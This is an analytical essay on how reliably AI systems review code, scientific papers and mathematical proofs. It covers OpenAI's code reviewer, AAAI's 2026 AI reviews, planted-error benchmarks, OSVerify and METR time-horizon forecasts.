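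This calculation leaves out missed bugs. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer wrong or trivial comments. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, which then catches nothing. In a talk, a member of the team says the most basic setting to adjust is how many issues the reviewer reports. When asked for every possible problem in a code change, GPT-5 found many real ones but also raised many false alarms.

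Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and by October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside changes a day. These figures suggest developers find many of the comments worth acting on, but they do not measure the share of bugs the reviewer catches. OpenAI tested that using bugs that earlier reviews had already found, so the number of bugs missed by both the reviewer and everyone else is unknown.

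Developers acted on 53% of the reviewer's comments on code changes that people wrote and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer may be less accurate on the agent's code, or developers may take less care with code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the difference small enough to call the reviewer similarly effective on both.

When OpenAI trains a model to write code, by contrast, it wants the automated checks to catch as many errors as possible. False alarms matter less there because no developer has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single reviewer used for both jobs could fail at both.

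AAAI tried AI comments in its 2026 review process, giving each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. A multi-stage system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper. It looked separately for problems in areas such as the evaluations and the mathematics, then criticised and revised its own draft.

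Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate AI and human reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher on six criteria, with their largest lead, 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They scored worse on the other three: respondents thought they focused more on minor issues, made more technical errors and gave unhelpful suggestions slightly more often. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. People chose whether to respond, so those with strong views may be over-represented.

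The committee members' answers show how far the AI was from replacing them:

| Statement about the AI review | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| It found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human reviewer would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

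The system would be unacceptable as a sole reviewer at most of the stakes in the first table, because it overlooks things people would have caught and found only 64% of the errors in the team's own planted-error test. It could still be worthwhile as an additional source of comments, even if it influenced only one reader in seven. The computing costs under $1 per paper, which hardly affects the calculation. But if three people read each AI review for ten minutes, the reading would take about 11,500 hours in total. Readers' time is therefore the scheme's largest burden, and respondents' written complaints about length and nitpicking bear directly on it.

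The survey could not establish whether the 13.8% changed their minds for good reasons. That would require checking which of the changed evaluations were right. Some respondents worried that AI reviews would mislead reviewers and decision-makers.

### A second reader

A second reader is supposed to catch what the first one misses. If a human reviewer catches 60% of flawed papers and an AI reviewer catches half of the rest, together they catch 80%, provided that the human reads as carefully as before.

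She may catch less if she knows an AI has also read the paper. If her own catch rate falls to 20% and the AI catches half of what she misses, the two together catch 60%, the same as she would have caught alone. In general, if her catch rate was *d*₁ without the AI, and the AI catches a share *d*₂ of what she misses, her own rate must stay above (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₂) for the pair to do better than she did. An AI that catches only 20% of what she misses can still help, but only if her own rate stays above 50%.

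OpenAI's team sees a serious risk that developers could start to treat a review without comments from its AI code reviewer as a guarantee. The AI would then be close to a sole reviewer, even though OpenAI accepted that it would miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. So far, the team has seen fewer bug fixes after changes go into use, which is some evidence that developers are still checking.

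Research on automated aids in other fields gives a rough idea of how accurate a second opinion must be. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined experiments in which people did a task with the help of an imperfect diagnostic system, such as an alarm. They estimated that an aid improves performance if it is right more than about 70% of the time and makes it worse below that. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

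The 65% crossover refers to the share of the aid's verdicts that are correct. For a paper reviewer, this share is *bd* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*), where *b* is the fraction of submissions that are flawed, *d* is the catch rate and *a* is the false-alarm rate. If half of submissions are flawed and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a reviewer reaches 65% with a catch rate of 35%. If only 10% are flawed, a reviewer with the same false-alarm rate that catches nothing would be right 85.5% of the time. The crossover is therefore not a safe minimum for a journal that receives mostly sound papers.

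Rein and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a system that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The system was well above the crossover if they counted many of the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below it if they counted none. They also looked for a similar crossover in catch rates, false-alarm rates and the share of valid alerts, but the studies showed no reliable relationship between any of these and performance.

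The experiments Wickens and Dixon chose also had favourable conditions. Participants could see all the raw data the aid used, and they knew it made mistakes. Reviewers of a paper often have neither the raw data nor a good idea of how often the AI is wrong.

It is also unclear whether an aid should prioritize avoiding false alarms or avoiding misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect automation*, an experiment with an alerting system, found that aids that missed events hurt performance. An aid that gave four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on another task they were doing at the same time. OpenAI made the opposite choice for its code reviewer, accepting more misses to reduce false alarms. Both choices can be right if the harm from false alarms and misses differs between the two settings. When a glance is enough to dismiss an alarm,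 *R* and *F* are small, so an alarm is worth raising even if it is unlikely to be correct. An objection to a proof or a statistical analysis may take hours to dismiss, so it needs a higher chance of being correct.

People can also lose the benefit of a good aid by ignoring it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with help from an aid that, working alone and favouring neither answer, would have been right about 93% of the time. They performed close to what the least efficient ways of combining two opinions would predict, while pairs of people worked together much more efficiently. So the catch rate of a human and an AI together has to be measured, because their separate rates don't reliably predict it.

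### Sorting papers for human attention

An AI reviewer can also decide which papers experts should examine closely. Suppose a conference has 1,000 papers, 100 of them seriously flawed, and enough experts to examine 200 properly. If the experts choose papers at random, about 20 of the 200 will be flawed. If they examine 200 papers flagged by an AI that catches 60% of the flawed ones, 60 will be flawed. The AI triples the number of flawed papers the experts see, even though it misses 40% of the flawed papers and 70% of its flags are wrong.

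The other 800 papers still include 40 flawed ones. Nothing is lost if people treat these papers as they did before. But if they take the absence of a flag as approval, the AI becomes the sole reviewer of all 800 and must have the catch rate a sole reviewer needs. A conference that rejects the 200 flagged papers without examining them will throw out 140 sound ones, so this use requires a low false-alarm rate.

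Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, argues that developers of AI reviewers too often don't state what decision the review is meant to inform. She distinguishes integrity filtering, which looks for problems such as plagiarism, invented citations or results that the authors' own code cannot reproduce, from epistemic filtering, which tries to judge whether research is good. She thinks current AI systems are well suited to the first. For the second, developers borrow signs of quality from debates about scientific reform, such as whether the authors registered their analysis in advance or whether the result holds up in a new sample. These signs can mislead, since a false result can replicate when the studies share a measurement error, and a real effect can fail to replicate when the studies are too small.

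Hullman thinks that leaving the final decision to people does not solve this problem. If the developers cannot say what a flag means, an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to know how much weight to give it. People also tend to rely too heavily on flags when they lack the time or expertise to check them. She gives the example of a tool that reports how often a result survives changes to the analysis. Reviewers could mistake that fraction for the probability that the claim is true, although it depends on which changes somebody chose to include. Authors would also favour work that scores well. Hullman believes that people can game any filter of this kind, though some researchers want to halt AI reviewing until nobody can game it.

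She asks developers to state the property they want to know about, the signal the AI detects, the action it should inform, and the value of each outcome. Her worked example uses a statistical model fitted to 100 replications of psychology studies. The reviewer must decide whether to flag a result, and correctly flagging one is worth as much as correctly leaving one unflagged. The two signals are whether the original result was statistically significant and whether an exact replication succeeded.

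| Property of interest | Right without signals | Right with both signals | Value of the signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is large enough relative to the noise | 79.4% | 92.5% | 0.131 |
| The effect is in the reported direction | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0.000 |

For the first property, the best policy without signals is to flag everything, because only 20.6% of the results qualify. The signals pick out many of those that do. For the second, the best policy is to flag nothing, and the signals don't change that, because even a result that fails on both counts is at most 50% likely to have the wrong direction.

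That conclusion depends on both mistakes being equally bad. If missing a wrong direction did ten times as much harm as a needless flag, it would be worth flagging any result with more than a 1-in-11 chance of being in the wrong direction. The same two signals could then change the decision without being any more accurate.

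## What AI reviewers catch and miss, alone and in combination

By late 2026, the best AI reviewers found about 70% to 80% of the errors that researchers planted in scientific papers. Human reviewers in the *BMJ* trial had found about 30% of the major errors in the papers they reviewed, but the papers and errors were too different for a direct comparison. An editor acting on approval alone may need a higher catch rate than either group achieved. For the journal where half of submissions are flawed, the required rate was 90.5%.

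### Planted errors in real papers

The most detailed figures come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve AI reviewing systems on 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. All the preprints appeared after the models' training data ended.

The researchers made four copies of each paper, left one clean and put four errors in each of the other three: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error flipped the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one made an equation dimensionally absurd. A subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value from another paper, while a blatant one reversed that paper's conclusion.

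Two systems had the highest per-error catch rates in both fields:

| System and field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, astrophysics | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Skepthical, machine learning | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% |

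Skepthical, the researchers' own system, uses models from three companies, recomputes numbers with code, checks equations with computer algebra and reads the papers a manuscript cites. GPT-5.5 received Skepthical's instructions as one long prompt and had no tools. With a much shorter prompt that only listed the kinds of error to look for, it caught 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics, a rate statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's. But with that prompt, 17% of its objections to the clean copies were false, compared with 3% of Skepthical's.

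Catch rates depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When simply asked for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, caught 28.8% when asked for a referee report and 61.0% with Skepthical's instructions. It had the same tools both times, but it wrote 21 scripts to check the papers with Skepthical's instructions and none without them. Two small open models that other researchers had trained specifically to review papers caught less than 3% in either field. An editor who reads that AI reviewers catch 80% of planted errors therefore knows little about how many her journal's AI reviewer would catch.

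Citation errors were the hardest kind to catch. In astrophysics, only Skepthical caught at least 30% of them. Its design forces it to read the cited papers, which Claude Code could have downloaded but never did. Skepthical still missed more than half of the citation errors, most often because it never selected the relevant claim for checking. Several systems did much better in machine learning without opening the cited papers, partly because the models seemed to have memorized more of that literature. A reviewer that relies on memory in this way would be weakest in fields where it has memorized little.

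Subtle errors were usually harder to catch than blatant ones. The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. General errors were an exception. In machine learning, the reviewers together caught 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle ones were typos and repeated words, and the clear ones included conflicts between a paper's methods and its results. The overall catch rates therefore include typos, while most systems missed some errors that were much closer to a serious flaw.

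A panel of three AI models decided whether each review had found each error. For a single paper, one of the researchers made the same 132 decisions without seeing the panel's, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel decided that a review had found the error and the researcher decided it had not, so the published rates may be slightly too high.

On FLAWS, a benchmark published in November 2025, the best model, GPT-5, found 39.1% of the planted errors. Scores have risen since then, but the rise is not a clean measure of progress because the two benchmarks use different errors. OpenAIReview, another AI reviewer, has a reported score of 71.6% with GPT-5.5, close to Skepthical's. Newer models may do better. None of Zubeldia and colleagues' twelve systems used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which mathematicians were already using to check proofs by November 2026.

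### Why a low false-positive rate can mislead

Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. These rates measure what share of a system's flags on the clean copies a panel of judges considered clearly false, not what share of sound papers the system would reject.

Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the judges considered three of the flags (2.8%) false. Nearly all the flags had some basis or were at least arguable, but an editor who rejected every flagged paper might reject all 15. To use Skepthical as the sole reviewer, she would need a rule for deciding which flags are fatal, and the study did not test one.

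The false-positive rate, meaning the share of flags that are false, can also rise when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. On the clean machine-learning papers, the detailed instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

An author needs to know how likely a particular objection is to be right, which depends heavily on its type. Across the stronger systems, 3% of the general objections were false. Among objections to the mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematical objections may also take the longest to check. At an hour each, an author in machine learning would spend three hours checking for every mathematical objection that was not clearly false.

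### What planted errors leave untested

A planted error is in a specific place, and a reviewer can recognise it from the text, a calculation or a cited source. Zubeldia and colleagues left out whether a paper's experiments were adequate, whether it lacked a control and whether its results mattered. An experiment without a proper control can contain no local error and still fail to support its conclusion.

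Natural errors may also be harder to notice than planted ones. When someone changes a number in a finished paper, the rest of the paper often still agrees with the old number. An author who made the mistake herself would have based later calculations on it, leaving no contradiction to find. Catch rates on planted errors could therefore overstate how well reviewers catch natural ones, though nobody can measure the difference precisely without papers whose natural errors are all known.

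Readers' opinions of a review are a poor measure of how many errors it catches, and so is the share of its points that evidence supports. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a small model to investigate a paper step by step and cite evidence for each criticism. Human evaluators preferred its reviews to those of every competing system on three of four measures of quality, and an audit found that the cited evidence supported 98.3% of the points in its reviews. Yet in a separate test, its reviews identified only 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best competitor.

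*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined criticisms of real papers with no planted errors. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. An expert in the subfield judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which had the same manuscripts and often the authors' code.

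GPT-5.2 had a combined score of 60.0% for the three qualities, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised.

The format probably helped the AI models. Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained almost nine on average. A reviewer allowed only five can leave out its weaker objections. The human reviewers were also writing for an editor and did not know that anyone would grade each remark.

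The experts identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Most of the incorrect criticisms came from three of them: the models did not know a subfield's methodological conventions, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, or treated minor issues as serious. The last would matter most to an editor who wanted a verdict, because it could lead an AI reviewer to reject sound papers.

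This kind of study can show that a criticism is good, but not what share of a paper's flaws the reviewers found, because the experts never see a flaw that every reviewer missed. All 82 papers were eventually published, so few of them probably contained a flaw that invalidated a main claim.

Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into an automatic test, PeerReview Bench. The best of the newer models they report, Claude Opus 4.7, had an F1 score of 50.5%. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are good with the share of known good criticisms that the reviewer makes. F1 cannot be converted into a catch rate, because a score near 50% could come from a reviewer that does moderately well on both, or from one that makes only 37% of the known good criticisms, though 80% of its criticisms are good.

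### When more reviews stop helping

Skepthical, the most expensive AI review system in Zubeldia and colleagues' comparison, cost $2.41 per paper. At that price, an editor can afford to commission many more reviews if one misses too much.

If each reviewer catches a share *d* of serious flaws and their misses are independent, *k* reviewers together miss a share (1 − *d*)^*k*. With a catch rate of 70%, four reviewers would together miss less than 1% of serious flaws.

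Suppose instead that 15% of flaws are of a kind no reviewer can detect. If each reviewer catches about 82% of the remaining flaws, it still catches 70% overall.

| Number of reviews | Flaws missed if misses are independent | Flaws missed if 15% are invisible to every reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15.0% |

A single review has the same catch rate in both cases. A second review raises the combined catch rate in both, but in the last column, reviews after the third add almost nothing, and the rate can't rise above 85% however many reviews the editor buys.

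Adding reviewers also produces more false alarms, even when the extra reviewers catch nothing new. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of sound papers and the editor rejects a paper whenever any reviewer does, five reviewers will reject about 23% of sound papers.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much the errors caught by different systems overlap, using a correlation that is 0 when two systems overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 when they catch exactly the same errors. In astrophysics, the correlation between pairs of systems ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54, and it was 0.27 for Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions. Skepthical alone missed 29% of the errors. Given the two systems' separate catch rates, the correlation implies that together they would miss about 17%, compared with about 11% if their misses were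 independent.

These two systems were almost independent on errors in numbers and on errors in citations, with a correlation of about 0.04 for each type. Together they would catch about 98% of the number errors and 60% of the citation errors. Much of the overlap in the errors they miss therefore comes from both systems being weak on citations, and a third system that was good at citations could reduce it. Each of these figures is based on only 45 errors, so the 98% in particular could easily be a few points too high.

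Independence between AI reviewers seems to come from using different methods. Skepthical and Claude Code both use Claude Opus 4.7, but Skepthical reads the cited papers and Claude Code writes its own checks. In Kim and colleagues' study, three models from different companies worked within the same agent program under the same instructions. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21% on the study's measure, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Kim and colleagues conclude that a panel of AI reviewers would probably reduce the range of perspectives on a paper. The two studies use different measures, so they only tentatively support the idea that varying the method helps more than varying the model.

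The results reported for OpenAIReview also suggest that different models catch many of the same errors. Pooling the findings of six models raised the catch rate to 83.3%, from 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. If GPT-5.5 was one of the six, the other five together added about as much as five independent reviewers that each caught only 10% of errors. They probably caught far more than that on their own, but most of the errors they caught were ones GPT-5.5 had also caught.

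Asking one model to review the same work repeatedly is the least promising way to combine reviews. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* had a model judge each mathematical solution up to 64 times and used the share of votes against the solution to decide whether to reject it. With false alarms limited to 5%, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the catch rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on one set of problems and left it at 35.6% on another. Extra votes gave a more precise estimate of how often the model would reject a solution, but did not change how often it would do so.

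### OSVerify: proposing errors and validating them

The same paper introduces OSVerify, which tries to improve a model's reviews by splitting the work into two tasks. Its Stanford developers have in mind a mathematician who has many AI-generated solutions, few of them valid, and time to read only some. She does not want the filter to discard a rare valid solution, so they cap the false-alarm rate (the share of valid solutions wrongly rejected) at, for example, 5%, and then maximise the catch rate (the share of invalid solutions rejected). They can prioritise keeping valid solutions because a person reads everything that OSVerify passes.

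An agent first proposes possible errors after examining the whole solution. A model then splits the solution into two consecutive parts, and splits each part again unless it is too small to divide. The agent examines each part separately, with the rest of the solution still in view. Examining the whole can reveal a flawed strategy, while examining one part focuses attention on individual claims. The agent is meant to propose at least one genuine fatal error for as many invalid solutions as possible, even if it also raises many false suspicions.

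Another agent, the validator, then receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. It judges each error 16 times, and the share of "substantial" verdicts becomes the error's score. The solution's score is the highest score among its proposed errors, since one substantial error is enough to invalidate it. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold, which the user sets to keep false alarms below the cap.

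The design depends on errors being easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer has to search the entire solution to find an error, but only has to examine one claim to confirm it. The developers tested this by having the same model judge whole solutions and then individual proposed errors. Its ability to separate good from bad scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison is not exact, because experts labelled the solutions while another AI model labelled the proposed errors.

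The main tests used two relatively weak models, to imitate problems beyond a reviewer's own ability. Putnam100 contains solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for university students, and Hard2Verify contains AI-written solutions to competition problems. FirstProof-Eval contains proofs for the research problems of First Proof. With one of the weak models, gpt-oss-120b, and false alarms limited to 5%, the catch rates were:

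| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole solution | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros arose because a single judgement rejected too many valid solutions, so the only way to stay within the cap was to accept everything. More computing alone does not explain OSVerify's advantage over voting. On Putnam100, with a limit of about 128,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per solution for both methods, voting caught 41.4% of invalid solutions and OSVerify caught 86.2%.

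For the last row, the developers trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when it correctly distinguished the substantial ones from the rest. This helped on two of the three sets, but not on Hard2Verify, where the validator was already confirming nearly all the genuine errors it received. Splitting the solutions into still smaller parts brought little further gain on any set. The validator can only confirm errors that the proposing agent suggests, so OSVerify misses at least the errors that agent overlooks.

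At research level, AI reviewers still miss many flawed proofs. Suppose a producer succeeds 1% of the time and the filter has the catch rates and false-alarm limit from the FirstProof-Eval column. Without a filter, a mathematician would read about 100 proofs for each valid one she found. She would read about 68 with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with the trained version. OSVerify would cut her reading by more than half, but she would still have to check the proofs that passed.

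The sets are small. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid proofs, so a 5% cap on false alarms allows only one. The developers also chose the thresholds for these results on the same solutions they used to measure the catch rates. They then ran a fairer test, setting the threshold on 100 other valid solutions to Putnam competition problems. OSVerify rejected 2 of the 50 valid solutions in Putnam100 and caught 45 of the 58 invalid ones, or 77.6%. Voting caught none, because even a unanimous vote against a solution fell short of the threshold. The developers did not repeat this test on research proofs.

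Even the experts' labels contained errors. Mathematicians had marked each step of the Hard2Verify solutions and passed 42 solutions. When OSVerify's developers re-examined those 42, they reclassified five as invalid, and another expert confirmed the change. One of the five relied on a theorem that does not exist. The mathematicians had therefore passed at least 3% of the solutions now counted as invalid. A benchmark with labels like these could not confirm that an AI reviewer catches 99% of flaws.

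### Mistakes in real manuscripts

OSVerify's developers also ran it with stronger models on eleven unpublished OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found a nontrivial mistake in each. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all eleven papers held after corrections.

An author would welcome such a reviewer, because uncorrected mistakes can mislead people who reuse a paper's lemmas. But none of these mistakes was a serious flaw. If an editor had used OSVerify to decide whether the main claims were right and had rejected all eleven papers, every rejection would have been a false alarm. The developers don't report how many objections the experts had to dismiss before confirming these mistakes, or how many other mistakes remained in the papers.

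Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, describes a case with more damaging errors. A mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two bases in representation theory coincide, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke it.

Liu and two colleagues wrote an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. They put an early draft through twelve rounds of AI checks, none of which found an error. OSVerify found an error affecting three places in the draft and suggested repairs. According to Liu, the twelve rounds used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while OSVerify ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* gives a slightly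 different list of models, without Fable, and adds that human readers had missed the error too.

If each of the twelve checks had an independent 30% chance of finding the error, there was about a 1.4% chance that all of them would miss it. Either this error was much harder to find than most, or the checks shared a blind spot. In both cases, twelve clean reports are much weaker evidence than they appear. An older model found the error, which suggests that the way OSVerify divides the work made the difference, though one case could be luck.

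The developers chose and reported all these cases themselves, and Liu also co-wrote the Manin paper. A success is more likely to be written up than a fatal error that OSVerify missed and somebody found later. The cases show that OSVerify can find errors that repeated reviews by strong models miss. They do not give its catch rate on research papers, and the benchmark figure for research proofs comes from much weaker models.

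### Checking a proof step by step

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses a stricter standard than OSVerify. Its agent accepts a proof only after justifying every step, whereas OSVerify passes a solution unless it can confirm an error.

The agent breaks the proof into small deductions and tries to write out each one in more detail without changing the argument. For each step, it records which earlier statements and outside theorems the step uses. It marks the step as verified only if it can prove each outside theorem or cite a precise source for it, and confirm that the theorem applies. It marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and it then rechecks the objection. All other steps stay open. If the agent stops making progress while steps are still open, it rejects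 the proof.

Sun tested this on 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge, 11 of them valid and 10 invalid according to human experts. To get credit for an invalid proof, a method also had to identify a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Correct overall, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
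| Codex, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The step-level agent caught every invalid proof but was no more accurate overall than a model that read one sentence at a time, because it passed one fewer invalid proof and wrongly flagged one more valid one. That is usually a good trade-off for a sole reviewer, but it might not be for a mathematician searching for rare valid proofs.

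Ten invalid proofs are far too few to establish a high catch rate. A reviewer that catches only 74% of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. Sun also chose most of the invalid proofs because experts had found unambiguous breakdowns in them, so proofs with less obvious errors could be harder to catch.

One invalid proof, written by Aletheia, repeatedly passed all three simpler methods. Its incorrect mathematics looked rigorous and was in an area the model did not know well. The methods all used closely related OpenAI models, and going through the proof sentence by sentence did not help. The step-level agent caught the error because it had to justify each outside theorem the proof relied on. Changing the method removed a shared blind spot, much as reading the cited papers helped Skepthical.

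The agent's three false alarms came from conventions that specialists take for granted. One valid proof concerned a subgroup of a certain type of Lie group, and mathematicians in that area assume that such groups can be represented by matrices. The agent did not assume this because the general definition does not guarantee it. When Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions, it accepted the proof. A specialist reading the report could probably dismiss such an objection in a sentence, but if the agent's verdict were final, a valid proof would be rejected.

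OSVerify caught about 60% of the invalid proofs in its larger set from the same challenge while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Sun's agent caught all ten invalid proofs in its set but wrongly rejected 27% of the valid ones. These results don't establish which system is the better reviewer, because the two make different trade-offs between catches and false alarms, and Sun's agent used a stronger model on fewer and probably easier proofs.

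Both results also call for caution because an AI reviewer that has already seen experts argue about a proof can reach the right verdict without being able to judge a new one. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. The same model caught only 12% of the planted astrophysics errors when asked for a referee report. The more specific request may explain some of the difference, but Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from online discussions of the First Proof problems.

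## Which becomes useful first once reliability is counted

A person can review a paper in hours or days, but writing it may take months. An AI system could therefore become a reliable reviewer before it can produce research, even if reviewing requires much higher reliability. Time horizons relate the length of a task to a system's success rate, so they give a rough estimate of which ability comes first and by how much.

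### Horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% and 80% horizons as the task lengths, measured in human time, at which its curve crosses those success rates.

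| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 19% |

The first three rows come from METR's original set of tasks and the last from a larger one. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. Someone who needed a system to succeed four times in five would therefore have seen almost no progress, despite the large gain at 50%.

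METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used for Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had already noted in January that the set contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. On 20 November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

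Estimates of how fast horizons grow also vary. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America puts the doubling time at four months.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Forecasts of when a reviewer will reach 99% reliability therefore have to extrapolate from much lower success rates.

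### The constant-failure-rate model

The simplest way to extrapolate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), who proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with tasks measured by how long a person would need. If *H* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*H*). Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks will complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

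This is what would happen if a task were a chain of small steps and failing any step ruined the whole task. The length of task that an agent can complete with success rate *q* is then

*H* × ln *q* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about 1/7, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. The 10% horizon is 3.3 times the 50% horizon.

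Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. If they double every four months, the lag is about two years.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a research project takes a person 60 working days and reviewing the result takes one. Suppose also that the producer is useful when it succeeds at 10% of projects, and that horizons double every four months and are the same for producing and reviewing. These figures are invented for illustration.

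To succeed 10% of the time, the producer needs a 50% horizon of 18 working days. If the reviewer must succeed 90% of the time, it needs a 50% horizon of 6.6 days. The system reaches 6.6 days about six months before it reaches 18, so reviewing becomes useful first. But if the reviewer must succeed 99% of the time, it needs a 50% horizon of 69 days, and reviewing becomes useful about eight months after producing.

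Let *x* be the length of the producing task, *y* the length of the reviewing task and *D* the doubling time. The delay between the two dates is

*D* × log₂[(*y*/*x*) × ln *p\** / ln *d\**]

This is positive when reviewing becomes useful later than producing. The order reverses when *d\** equals *p\** raised to the power *y*/*x*, which here is 0.1^(1/60), or about 96%.

The result depends heavily on how much longer producing takes than reviewing. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about three hours to review, a ratio of at least 333. For finding a difficult proof and carefully checking it, the ratio might be 10.

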